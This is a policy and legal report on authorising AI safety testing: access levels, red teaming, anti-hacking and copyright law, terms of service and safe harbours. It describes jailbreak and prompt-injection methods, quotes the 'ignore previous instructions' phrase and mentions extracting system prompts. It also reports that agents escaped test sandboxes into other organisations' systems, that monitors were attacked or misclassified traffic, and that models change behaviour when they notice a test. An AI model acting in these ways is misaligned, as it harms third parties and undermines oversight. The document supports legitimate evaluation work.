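# Authorising AI safety testing: who may evaluate which models, and with what written permission

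## Who tests AI models, and the kinds of permission involved

AI safety testing means examining an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this testing themselves. Nonprofits, consultancies, universities and government institutes do the rest, and they usually need permission. That may be the company's consent, a public licence or registration, or a legal rule that excuses a test that would otherwise break the law. Different bodies grant these permissions for different purposes, and the same test may require more than one.

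### Evaluations, red teaming and audits

A model evaluation is an experiment in which a tester gives a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure a capability, such as skill at hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Red teaming is testing in which the tester plays the adversary and tries to make the system fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can trust its statements or know that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor may test the model, but some audits involve no testing.

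One organisation can do all of this. In September 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October it reported on three weeks of red teaming, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November it published a review of a section of Anthropic's risk report, which is closer to an audit because METR was examining the company's written reasoning.

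The choice of word matters once a law requires one or the other. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe an Illinois statute, SB 315, which from 2028 requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit of their compliance with the statute. (Most such laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define it by capability, as a model no more than a year behind the best.) In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped devise the idea of licensed verifiers, called for a "crash test" of the products themselves rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. Such a test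 requires access to the model, whereas a compliance audit mainly requires access to documents and staff.

Even a well-run evaluation has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure the results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

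### Who does the testing

Developers have the easiest access to their models and the clearest conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

The next group is outsiders whom developers invite to test their models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside testers' financial ties to developers vary. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Accenture, a consultancy that evaluates Anthropic's systems, has a separate business relationship with the company to promote its tools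 to other firms. Whoever pays, Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the developers largely control what outsiders assess, who conducts the tests and what the public gets to read.

Unpaid researchers use only what any customer can buy or download. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that these researchers have found ways round safety measures, including weaknesses in less widely spoken languages. Established evaluators also sometimes work without the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "No company involvement".

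Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit these bodies' pre-release tests with finding problems that developers then fixed. Several national institutes also test models jointly, though a country that takes part may not be able to run such tests alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show any of them running a model, and there is no evidence that Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

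### Levels of access

What a tester can learn depends on how much access to the system the developer gives them. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) extended them to AI.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
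| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, more directed attacks |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Far more efficient attacks, study of internal mechanisms, a search for dormant abilities |
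| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing faults to their causes, checking the developer's claims |

An ordinary account gives black-box access. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the tester runs white-box procedures through an interface on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

When they wrote, the known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. They argue that this is not enough, first because a model has too many possible inputs to test. A tester can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot rule out failures with any finite number of questions. Black-box testers must also guess which inputs to try, whereas testers with the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, can use them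 to search for inputs that cause failures. Nor can black-box testers tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter around it. Testers who can train the model further can find abilities that the developer thought it had suppressed, because a small number of harmful training examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training.

One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's opinions. A black-box tester can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and compare them. If a tester with white-box access found that the model's internal activity contained no information about the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the model won't pander to users' political views. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, so their argument is partly about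 what white-box access could show as those tools improve.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access works whatever the model's internal design, carries less risk of leaks, and yields results faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The two papers conflict less than the title of the first suggests. A researcher who wants to know what a product does for its customers can learn a good deal from outputs, but a company that says its model lacks a dangerous ability needs more than outputs to support the claim.

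Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model from the information and time a tester also needs. One kind of black-box access they list is to a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This access matters a great deal for safety because the released product may decline a dangerous question that the underlying model could answer, so testing only the product can understate the danger if someone gets round the safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, testers often need 20 or more business days.

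Outside-the-box access has grown the most. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning and non-public information on how staff used and monitored them. Each company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. In March 2026 METR also placed an employee inside Anthropic for three weeks, the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment found that changing one software setting caused Anthropic's monitors to misclassify traffic from the company's own agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

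Testers who work inside a company do not necessarily get full access, however. METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI that summer investigating an incident and could not query the model involved. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers and office space in October but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It is therefore safer to ask what each tester could see than to rank testers on a single scale of access.

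### Competence, access and protection

People arguing about who should test AI tend to treat three questions as one: whether a tester is competent, whether that tester may use a particular model in a given way, and what protects the tester from a lawsuit, prosecution or the loss of an account if the test breaks a rule.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, allows an organisation to be designated as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a third-party assessor of AI that a public body has recognised, if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law does not require developers to obtain an IVO's evaluation, as Kalkar and colleagues note, so a designated organisation could have no model to test.

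A contract with a developer, by contrast, gives the tester access to the model, but the only evidence of competence it provides is that the developer found the tester suitable. It may also prevent the tester from publishing. Infobae reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and that those in the lowest need the company's approval to publish findings, while METR, in the highest, can publish over the company's objections, subject to narrow redactions. Adan and colleagues do not consider an evaluator independent if it has access but lacks control over methods, publication and continuity.

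A safe harbour protects researchers by promising that research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action or a suspended account. It does not give researchers deeper access to the model or show that they are skilled. The protection is also limited by the authority of whoever makes the promise. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it cannot waive the criminal law or consent on behalf of a third party whose computer the test disrupts.

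### Licensing a role and licensing an activity

"Licensed evaluator" can mean two things. Under a role licence, only licensed bodies may issue a report that the law requires, but everyone else remains free to test and publish. In the United States, for example, a listed company needs an audit report from a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but any journalist or investor may examine the company's published accounts and say they are wrong. Under an activity licence, nobody may carry out the activity without permission, as with driving a car on a public road.

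The American measures that Kalkar and colleagues survey mostly concern roles. A full role licence both recognises assessors and requires developers to use them, but several of these measures do only one. California's SB 813 recognises assessors without requiring anyone to use them, while Illinois's SB 315 requires a report from "qualified professionals". The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would do both by requiring large developers to undergo assessment every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) that the Commerce Department licenses. A second California bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. This is closer to regulating an activity, and its scope depends on who counts as an auditor.

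The distinction determines whether a university team can keep working once licensing begins. A role licence would not change what the team may legally do, but it could limit the team in practice if developers used it as a reason to give only licensed bodies access to their models. An activity licence would make unlicensed testing unlawful. That is hard to justify when the test consists of asking a chatbot ordinary questions, but much easier when it involves an act the law already forbids to everyone.

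### Four test cases

Four examples show how differently these permissions fall.

In the account test, a university team pays for an ordinary account and questions a public model to measure how often it helps with fraud. Black-box access suits this test because the team wants to know what a paying fraudster would get. The obstacle is the terms of service, the platform's contract with its users. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for this kind of research. If the platform suspended the account, the team could lose access that its other work depends on.

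In the pre-release test, a nonprofit wants an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off, to find out the worst the model could do. No customer account provides this access. Only the developer has the model, so access depends on its consent unless a law compels it to share. The developer has some reason for caution, since a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues acknowledge. Still, METR and SecureBio have both tested models of this kind.

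In the illegal-content test, a child-protection charity must learn whether an image model can produce illegal pictures of children. If the model can, a successful test creates those pictures. The developer's permission does not make this lawful, and the safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues propose explicitly excludes research that is already illegal. The charity might examine the training data instead. Casper and colleagues report that such audits have found child-abuse material in widely used datasets, but the audits only show what a model may have learned from and don't establish what it will generate. To run the test itself, the charity needs a statutory defence, a rule in legislation that makes the conduct lawful on stated conditions, such as the United Kingdom's testing defence.

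An agent test lets AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, act on a computer network to see whether they attack systems or get around controls. If the network is isolated and belongs to the evaluator, the test raises few questions of permission beyond the developer's. But the isolation can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which models under evaluation had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The owners of those systems had not given permission, and a developer could not have given it on their behalf.

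## What anti-hacking laws forbid

The main anti-hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal statute that both prosecutors and private companies can enforce. It punishes people who enter computers without permission. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that it has no exemption for research. An evaluator who broke into a developer's servers to study an unreleased model would clearly violate it. Cases are harder when evaluators already have some access, such as the university team with a paid account, and then break the platform's rules or persuade the model to break its own rules.

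### The elements of the offence

Section 1030(a)(2), the provision that matters most to testers, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The computer can be any machine connected to the internet, including the servers on which developers run their models. Courts have also read "obtains information" broadly. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), conclude that merely viewing data is probably enough. They also note that courts consider whether a person intended to gain access, not whether they intended harm, so a researcher's good motives are no defence. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

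The statute distinguishes two ways of lacking permission. A person acts "without authorization" by using a computer with no permission at all, as when an outsider guesses a password. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using a computer with permission but obtaining information there that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

A separate provision, section 1030(a)(5), covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. This can include someone who was allowed to use the computer. The provision also covers intruders who cause damage recklessly, and those who cause both damage and loss without being reckless.

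To sue under the CFAA, a private company must show more than a violation, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. "Damage" means impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

### What counts as permission

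The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His department allowed searches only for law enforcement, and a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3.

Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The majority read the phrase as covering only information that the person may not obtain by using that computer. On that reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X breaks the CFAA by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose. The government read "so" as referring to any limit on the circumstances of access, including limits in a private contract. Justice Thomas, dissenting,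 reached a similar conclusion from the word "entitled", because whether people are entitled to something usually depends on the circumstances. The majority replied that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people, including employees who check sports scores at work and anyone who uses a pseudonym on Facebook.

Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down inquiry," a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the majority did not decide whether, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr had urged, only technical barriers count as gates. An analysis in Lawfare points to a footnote suggesting that the test might rest on authentication, such as a password check.

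A year earlier, a federal trial court in Washington had considered something close to the account test. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to create fake profiles on employment websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers argued that the First Amendment protected them from prosecution. The court held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, so it dismissed the constitutional claim as moot. The researchers had some reason to fear prosecution. In *Van Buren*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Sandvig* for Justice Department testimony that the government could prosecute terms-of-service violations that caused only trivial harm.

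A system's owner can also withdraw permission. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts. With its users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaching Facebook's terms would not by itself have broken the anti-hacking law, but that Power had no authorisation after the letter, whatever its users had agreed to. The time Facebook's staff had spent investigating and responding was enough to meet the $5,000 threshold.

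The same court reached a different result in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), although LinkedIn had sent a letter too. hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and sold employers analyses of their workforce. Applying *Van Buren*, the court seriously doubted that the CFAA covered this copying, because public pages have no access restrictions. It upheld a preliminary injunction that let hiQ continue, but did not finally decide the question. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

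Most leading AI models require an account, as Facebook did. The university team therefore probably keeps its permission under the CFAA if it breaches the terms, but probably loses it if the developer sends a letter that names the team and withdraws its access. If the team then opened new accounts under other email addresses, it would be in much the same position as Power. It is less clear whether an automatic suspension without explanation ends permission. The court in *Power Ventures* said that getting round an IP address block would not by itself amount to access without permission, since a blocked user may not know why the block is there.

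### Adversarial prompts

If a model refuses a request, a team measuring how far it helps with fraud will rephrase the request, put it in a story, translate it or add apparent gibberish, because fraudsters would do the same. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar class such attacks as prompt injection, meaning input that makes an AI application behave in ways its designer did not intend. The standard example begins "ignore previous instructions".

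Their analysis starts from how a typical application handles a request. A filter checks the user's text and drops forbidden requests. The application adds a system prompt, which contains instructions the user cannot see, and passes both to the model. Another filter then checks the model's answer. The user has permission to enter text, so liability under section 1030(a)(2) depends on whether the system prompt, the model or its training data are separate "areas" that this permission does not cover.

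*Van Buren* supports two answers to whether a prompt can exceed authorised access. In some passages the Court described exceeding access as entering a part of the computer. On that view a prompt does not exceed access, because the user never leaves the input box. Albert and colleagues compare this user to a thief who speaks through a closed door and fools the person inside into revealing a secret. But the Court also wrote of obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits", which need not involve entering anything. If instructions and filters can put information off limits, a prompt that extracts it could exceed authorised access. Albert and colleagues think the case for liability is reasonable but not conclusive.

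They also think liability would widen if a court treated the model as a single large database with no internal areas. But under the gates test, this would seem to narrow liability for anyone with an account, because there would be no closed area left to reach.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) is more sceptical. It distinguishes using a model's output to hack someone else's website, which may well violate the CFAA, from persuading a model to produce content that its developer wanted to block. Persuading the model involves no stolen password or bypassed code, only questions that the model answers. The paper finds it a stretch to call it hacking even when users download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given them the whole model.

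The sceptical view is stronger for the account test described here. When a model drafts a fraudulent email, it composes new text rather than retrieving a file the developer had locked away, so it is hard to say which area of the computer the team has entered. The legal risk is greater if the same team extracts a confidential system prompt, private training data or another customer's conversation, because that information existed before the test and the developer had tried to keep it from users. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still called the CFAA's application to adversarial attacks on AI an open question in early 2025.

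In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss claims in the newspaper's copyright infringement suit, so the court was not asked to rule on the CFAA.

The damage provision concerns a prompt's effect on the system. A prompt plausibly counts as sending "information" or a "command", but courts have generally held that damage means disrupting a system, not leaking information from it. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a union's campaign of calls and emails had clogged a housebuilder's systems, and the appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound system or reduces the owner's ability to use it. Ordinary questioning does neither. An automated test that slowed the service for other customers might cause damage, and so might an attack on a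 chatbot's memory that changed its answers to other people. Albert and colleagues point out that even then it could be hard to prove that the prompt caused the change, because models also develop unplanned behaviour.

The same paper goes further and suggests that a developer's costs in responding to a leak could be enough for liability where an intruder had no authorisation at all. This looks doubtful, because the paper reads section 1030(a)(5)(C) as requiring damage or loss, and the statute requires both. Response costs matter more in deciding whether a company can sue over some other violation. In *Power Ventures* the court counted staff time, but in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court later described the statute's definitions of damage and loss as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. Some courts have relied on that remark to reject civil claims. A developer would have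 difficulty in those courts if its only complaint was the time its staff spent reading a team's results.

Indirect prompt injection adds a problem of intent. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and another person's AI tool reads and follows them. The person whose tool gains the access did not mean to do anything wrong, and the attacker may never have touched the target computer. Albert and colleagues therefore consider liability less likely than for direct attacks. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, likewise argues that gaps in cybercrime law leave such attacks uncovered, even though they can leak credentials or delete backups. Even if the law does not cover an evaluator's test, a test page that strangers' AI tools can read may harm those strangers.

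A defendant could also invoke the First Amendment. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority tried to use the damage provision to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge suggested that the provision's words, "program, information, code, or command", had a technical meaning that did not cover a talk to an audience, but the case settled before he wrote an opinion. Albert and colleagues expect courts to be more receptive to this argument when the "attack" is a sentence in English, but they acknowledge that a court might treat a prompt like computer code, as an instruction that a machine carries out, and give it less protection.

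### The Justice Department's charging policy

Department of Justice policy allows fewer prosecutions than the statute might. Under *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for government lawyers that took its present form on 19 May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended to carry out, good-faith security research. According to the department's announcement, the policy had not included this instruction before.

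To meet the definition, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct, in good faith, "a security flaw or vulnerability", and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of the class of devices or online services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

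Tests for bias or dangerous advice fit this definition badly, because the test itself must look for a security flaw. The definition mentions "safety" only in the condition about how the researcher uses the results. A jailbreak is arguably a vulnerability, since it defeats a control that the developer installed, but this is much harder to argue when a model gives worse loan advice to women in reply to an ordinary question. HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. Its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to cover good-faith research on discrimination, toxic content, misinformation and similar harms. Longpre and colleagues extended the department's definition in the same way for their safe-harbour proposal, but their wording does not bind prosecutors.

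Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reports that Nicole Argentieri, a senior Justice Department official, said independent AI research can protect against discrimination and bias as well as security problems. The framework she was discussing advises organisations on how to receive reports of flaws and does not govern charging decisions. In May 2026 the charging policy still had its May 2022 date and the same definition.

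Another part of the policy also covers the account test, so the gap matters less there. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration, not merely a contract, divides the computer into areas and the defendant entered an area closed to them. They also may not bring such a case solely because a user broke the terms of a web service that lets the public register, free or paid, without human intervention. This limit applies to ordinary chatbot accounts, whether the team is testing for security flaws or for bias.

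If the developer sends a clear cease-and-desist letter that the team receives and understands, the Department of Justice treats the team as unauthorised from then on, much as the court did in *Power Ventures*. The team would then need to rely on the research clause, and a team studying security would have a better claim to it than a team studying bias.

Even a researcher who meets every condition gets limited protection. The policy expressly creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a developer can sue over research that the government would not prosecute. State prosecutors can also ignore it, because they enforce their own statutes. California's computer crime law closely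 resembles the CFAA, and the Ninth Circuit found Power Ventures liable under both. The policy also covers only CFAA charges, so it would not help the child-protection charity in the illegal-content test, whose legal problem is the pictures themselves.

### The ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be such a work, so some researchers feared that getting past a model's safeguards would break this law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban is "more likely than not" to hinder lawful uses over the following three years (Federal Register, 2024).

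Good-faith security research already had an exemption. In the round that ended in October 2024, HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and several academics supported a petition for another exemption covering research on bias and other questions of AI trustworthiness. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of this research.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) the Register recommended refusing the petition, largely because she thought the researchers did not need it. They had described three obstacles, and she doubted that getting past any of them was circumvention:

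- **Accounts.** A banned user who opens a new account with valid credentials does not circumvent anything.
- **Rate limits.** Researchers can stay within a cap on the number of requests by pausing between them.
- **Safeguards.** Filters, system prompts and safety training do not require users to supply a key or apply any process before the system will answer, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

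She was also unpersuaded that fine-tuning, which means further training a model on new examples, was circumvention. Research in the record showed that even harmless fine-tuning could accidentally weaken safety training, which suggested that safety training was not an effective access control.

The evidence of harm was weak as well. Researchers in one jailbreak study had limited their tests of Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Midjourney, an image-generation service, had repeatedly banned an artist who was showing that it reproduced copyrighted images, and he had opened new accounts and finished the work. The Register accepted that such measures hindered researchers. But the companies had imposed them through control of their own platforms, so an exemption would not have prevented any suspensions, and there was no evidence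 that section 1201 had deterred anyone. She also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Register consults, partly disagreed. It thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a system prompt would be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. This is close to the distinction that matters under the CFAA, between making a model write something new and making it disclose something hidden.

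The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full. A Copyright Office official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision concerned the scope of section 1201, not whether the research was worthwhile. Some researchers counted the refusal as a win. In Security Magazine, Alger (2024) quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, as saying that good-faith researchers could now use the techniques the Register had discussed without fear of reprisal under the Act.

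That goes slightly too far, since a court could disagree with the Register, and she considered only online services and the techniques in the record before her. Her conclusion on new accounts also does not apply to the CFAA. A banned tester who registers again may be safe under section 1201 but still be accessing the platform without authorisation if the platform has sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Register invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show that section 1201 caused their difficulties. The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027.

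### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 relies more heavily on the owner's consent. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control access "of the kind in question" or has consent from someone who is. The prosecution need not prove that the defendant got past a barrier, caused damage or obtained anything.

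In the *Allison* case of 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that permission to view some accounts was not permission to view others of the same kind. An American Express employee in Florida was allowed to view only the customer accounts assigned to her, but the computer system let her open others. She opened them and passed details to people who used them for fraud. The employer's instructions were enough to limit her permission under British law, whereas under the US charging policy her case would depend on whether code or configuration had closed those accounts to her.

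This makes the developer's terms more important for the account test than they are in the United States. A prosecutor could argue that the developer consents to ordinary questions but not to attempts to defeat its safeguards, and that a team that has read the terms knows this. The team could answer that it has consent to the relevant kind of access, which is sending text to the model and reading the reply, and that the terms only restrict what it may do with that access. The wording of the Act allows both arguments.

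Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about that risk. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of an email system implicitly consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. The same reasoning could apply to an evaluator who floods a chatbot with automated prompts. Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used in such crimes, which could affect anyone who publishes attack software.

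The EU's Directive 2013/40 sets minimum offences that member states must include in their criminal law. States must punish anyone who intentionally and "without right" accesses all or part of an information system by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also punish serious interference with systems or data, the interception of non-public transmissions, and the supply of certain tools for committing these offences. Recital 17, an explanatory passage, says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not bring criminal liability if it is the only basis for the prosecution.

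| | United States: CFAA | United Kingdom: 1990 Act | European Union: 2013 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the person get past a barrier? | Yes, a "gate", which may or may not have to be technical | No | Yes, a security measure |
| Is breaking the terms of service enough? | Probably not | Unsettled, because it depends on what the owner consented to | It should not be, according to recital 17 |
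| Maximum prison term for basic access | One year, rising to ten in aggravated or repeat cases | Two years | National law must allow at least two years |

The directive is therefore more lenient than the British Act towards the account test, provided that a model's refusals and filters are not a "security measure". If a court decided that they were, a tester who jailbroke the model could lose the protection that the directive gives to people who merely break rules. National laws may also be stricter than the directive requires.

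More than one of these laws can apply to the same test. The directive requires a member state to claim jurisdiction over an offence if either the offender or the targeted computer was on its territory at the time. A university team in Paris that tests a model on servers in Virginia has to consider both French law and the CFAA.

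## Platform rules and written permission from the developer

A test that breaks no anti-hacking law may still break a contract. Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts its terms of service, including usage policies that ban far more than the criminal law does. If a tester breaks these terms, the company can suspend the account or sue. For example, hiQ lost to LinkedIn for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement, not for hacking.

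### What the terms forbid

Usage policies ban certain outputs, such as hate speech, misinformation and abusive images, whatever the user's reason. They also ban attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers in early 2024 and found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the testing behind published research on jailbreaks. Software contracts also commonly forbid reverse engineering, which means trying to work out how a product is built. A team that used a chatbot's answers to reconstruct its hidden instructions might breach such a clause without seeing any code.

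The account test is likely to breach both the ban on certain outputs and the ban on getting past safeguards.

The wording varies a good deal. Cohere told customers in its usage policy, as quoted by Longpre and colleagues, that "Intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.) Customers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack. Midjourney, by contrast, warned users in its December 2023 terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

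In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic invites outsiders to look for security flaws but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The exclusion leaves such testing under the ordinary terms rather than prohibiting it. However, the policy's promise not to sue apparently doesn't cover these testers, even though Anthropic asks people to email it about any jailbreaks they find.

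Researchers who download a model have no account to lose, but they still accept a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual-property lawsuit.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and 22 colleagues published their proposal for a safe harbour in March 2024. Many of them tested models themselves, and one, Reid Southen, was the artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and blanket bans on email addresses and credit cards made it hard to start again. The group withheld most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't tell how often these suspensions happened or how the companies would have explained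 them.

Companies gave suspended researchers little information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published much about how they enforced their policies, and only Google and Inflection told users why a request was blocked. The review found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney but not at the other four. No company did all three, and Meta and Cohere did none. The group also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research and received no reply, although OpenAI's publication policy stressed that the wider world should be able to evaluate its models.

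This uncertainty can change what people study. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder attacks, waiting to see what happened to whoever went first, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the work was on Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed. It left out people whom the rules had deterred from testing, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But they also drew it from themselves and their colleagues, some of whom had a grievance.

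OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours, but these mainly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

The proposal separates legal protection from technical protection. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, does not bring claims under copyright law's ban on circumvention, and waives any conflicting terms of use for that research only. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In return, researchers test only the listed systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details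 confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they stop and report it. Unlike the older safe harbours, this one covers every kind of output that a usage policy forbids.

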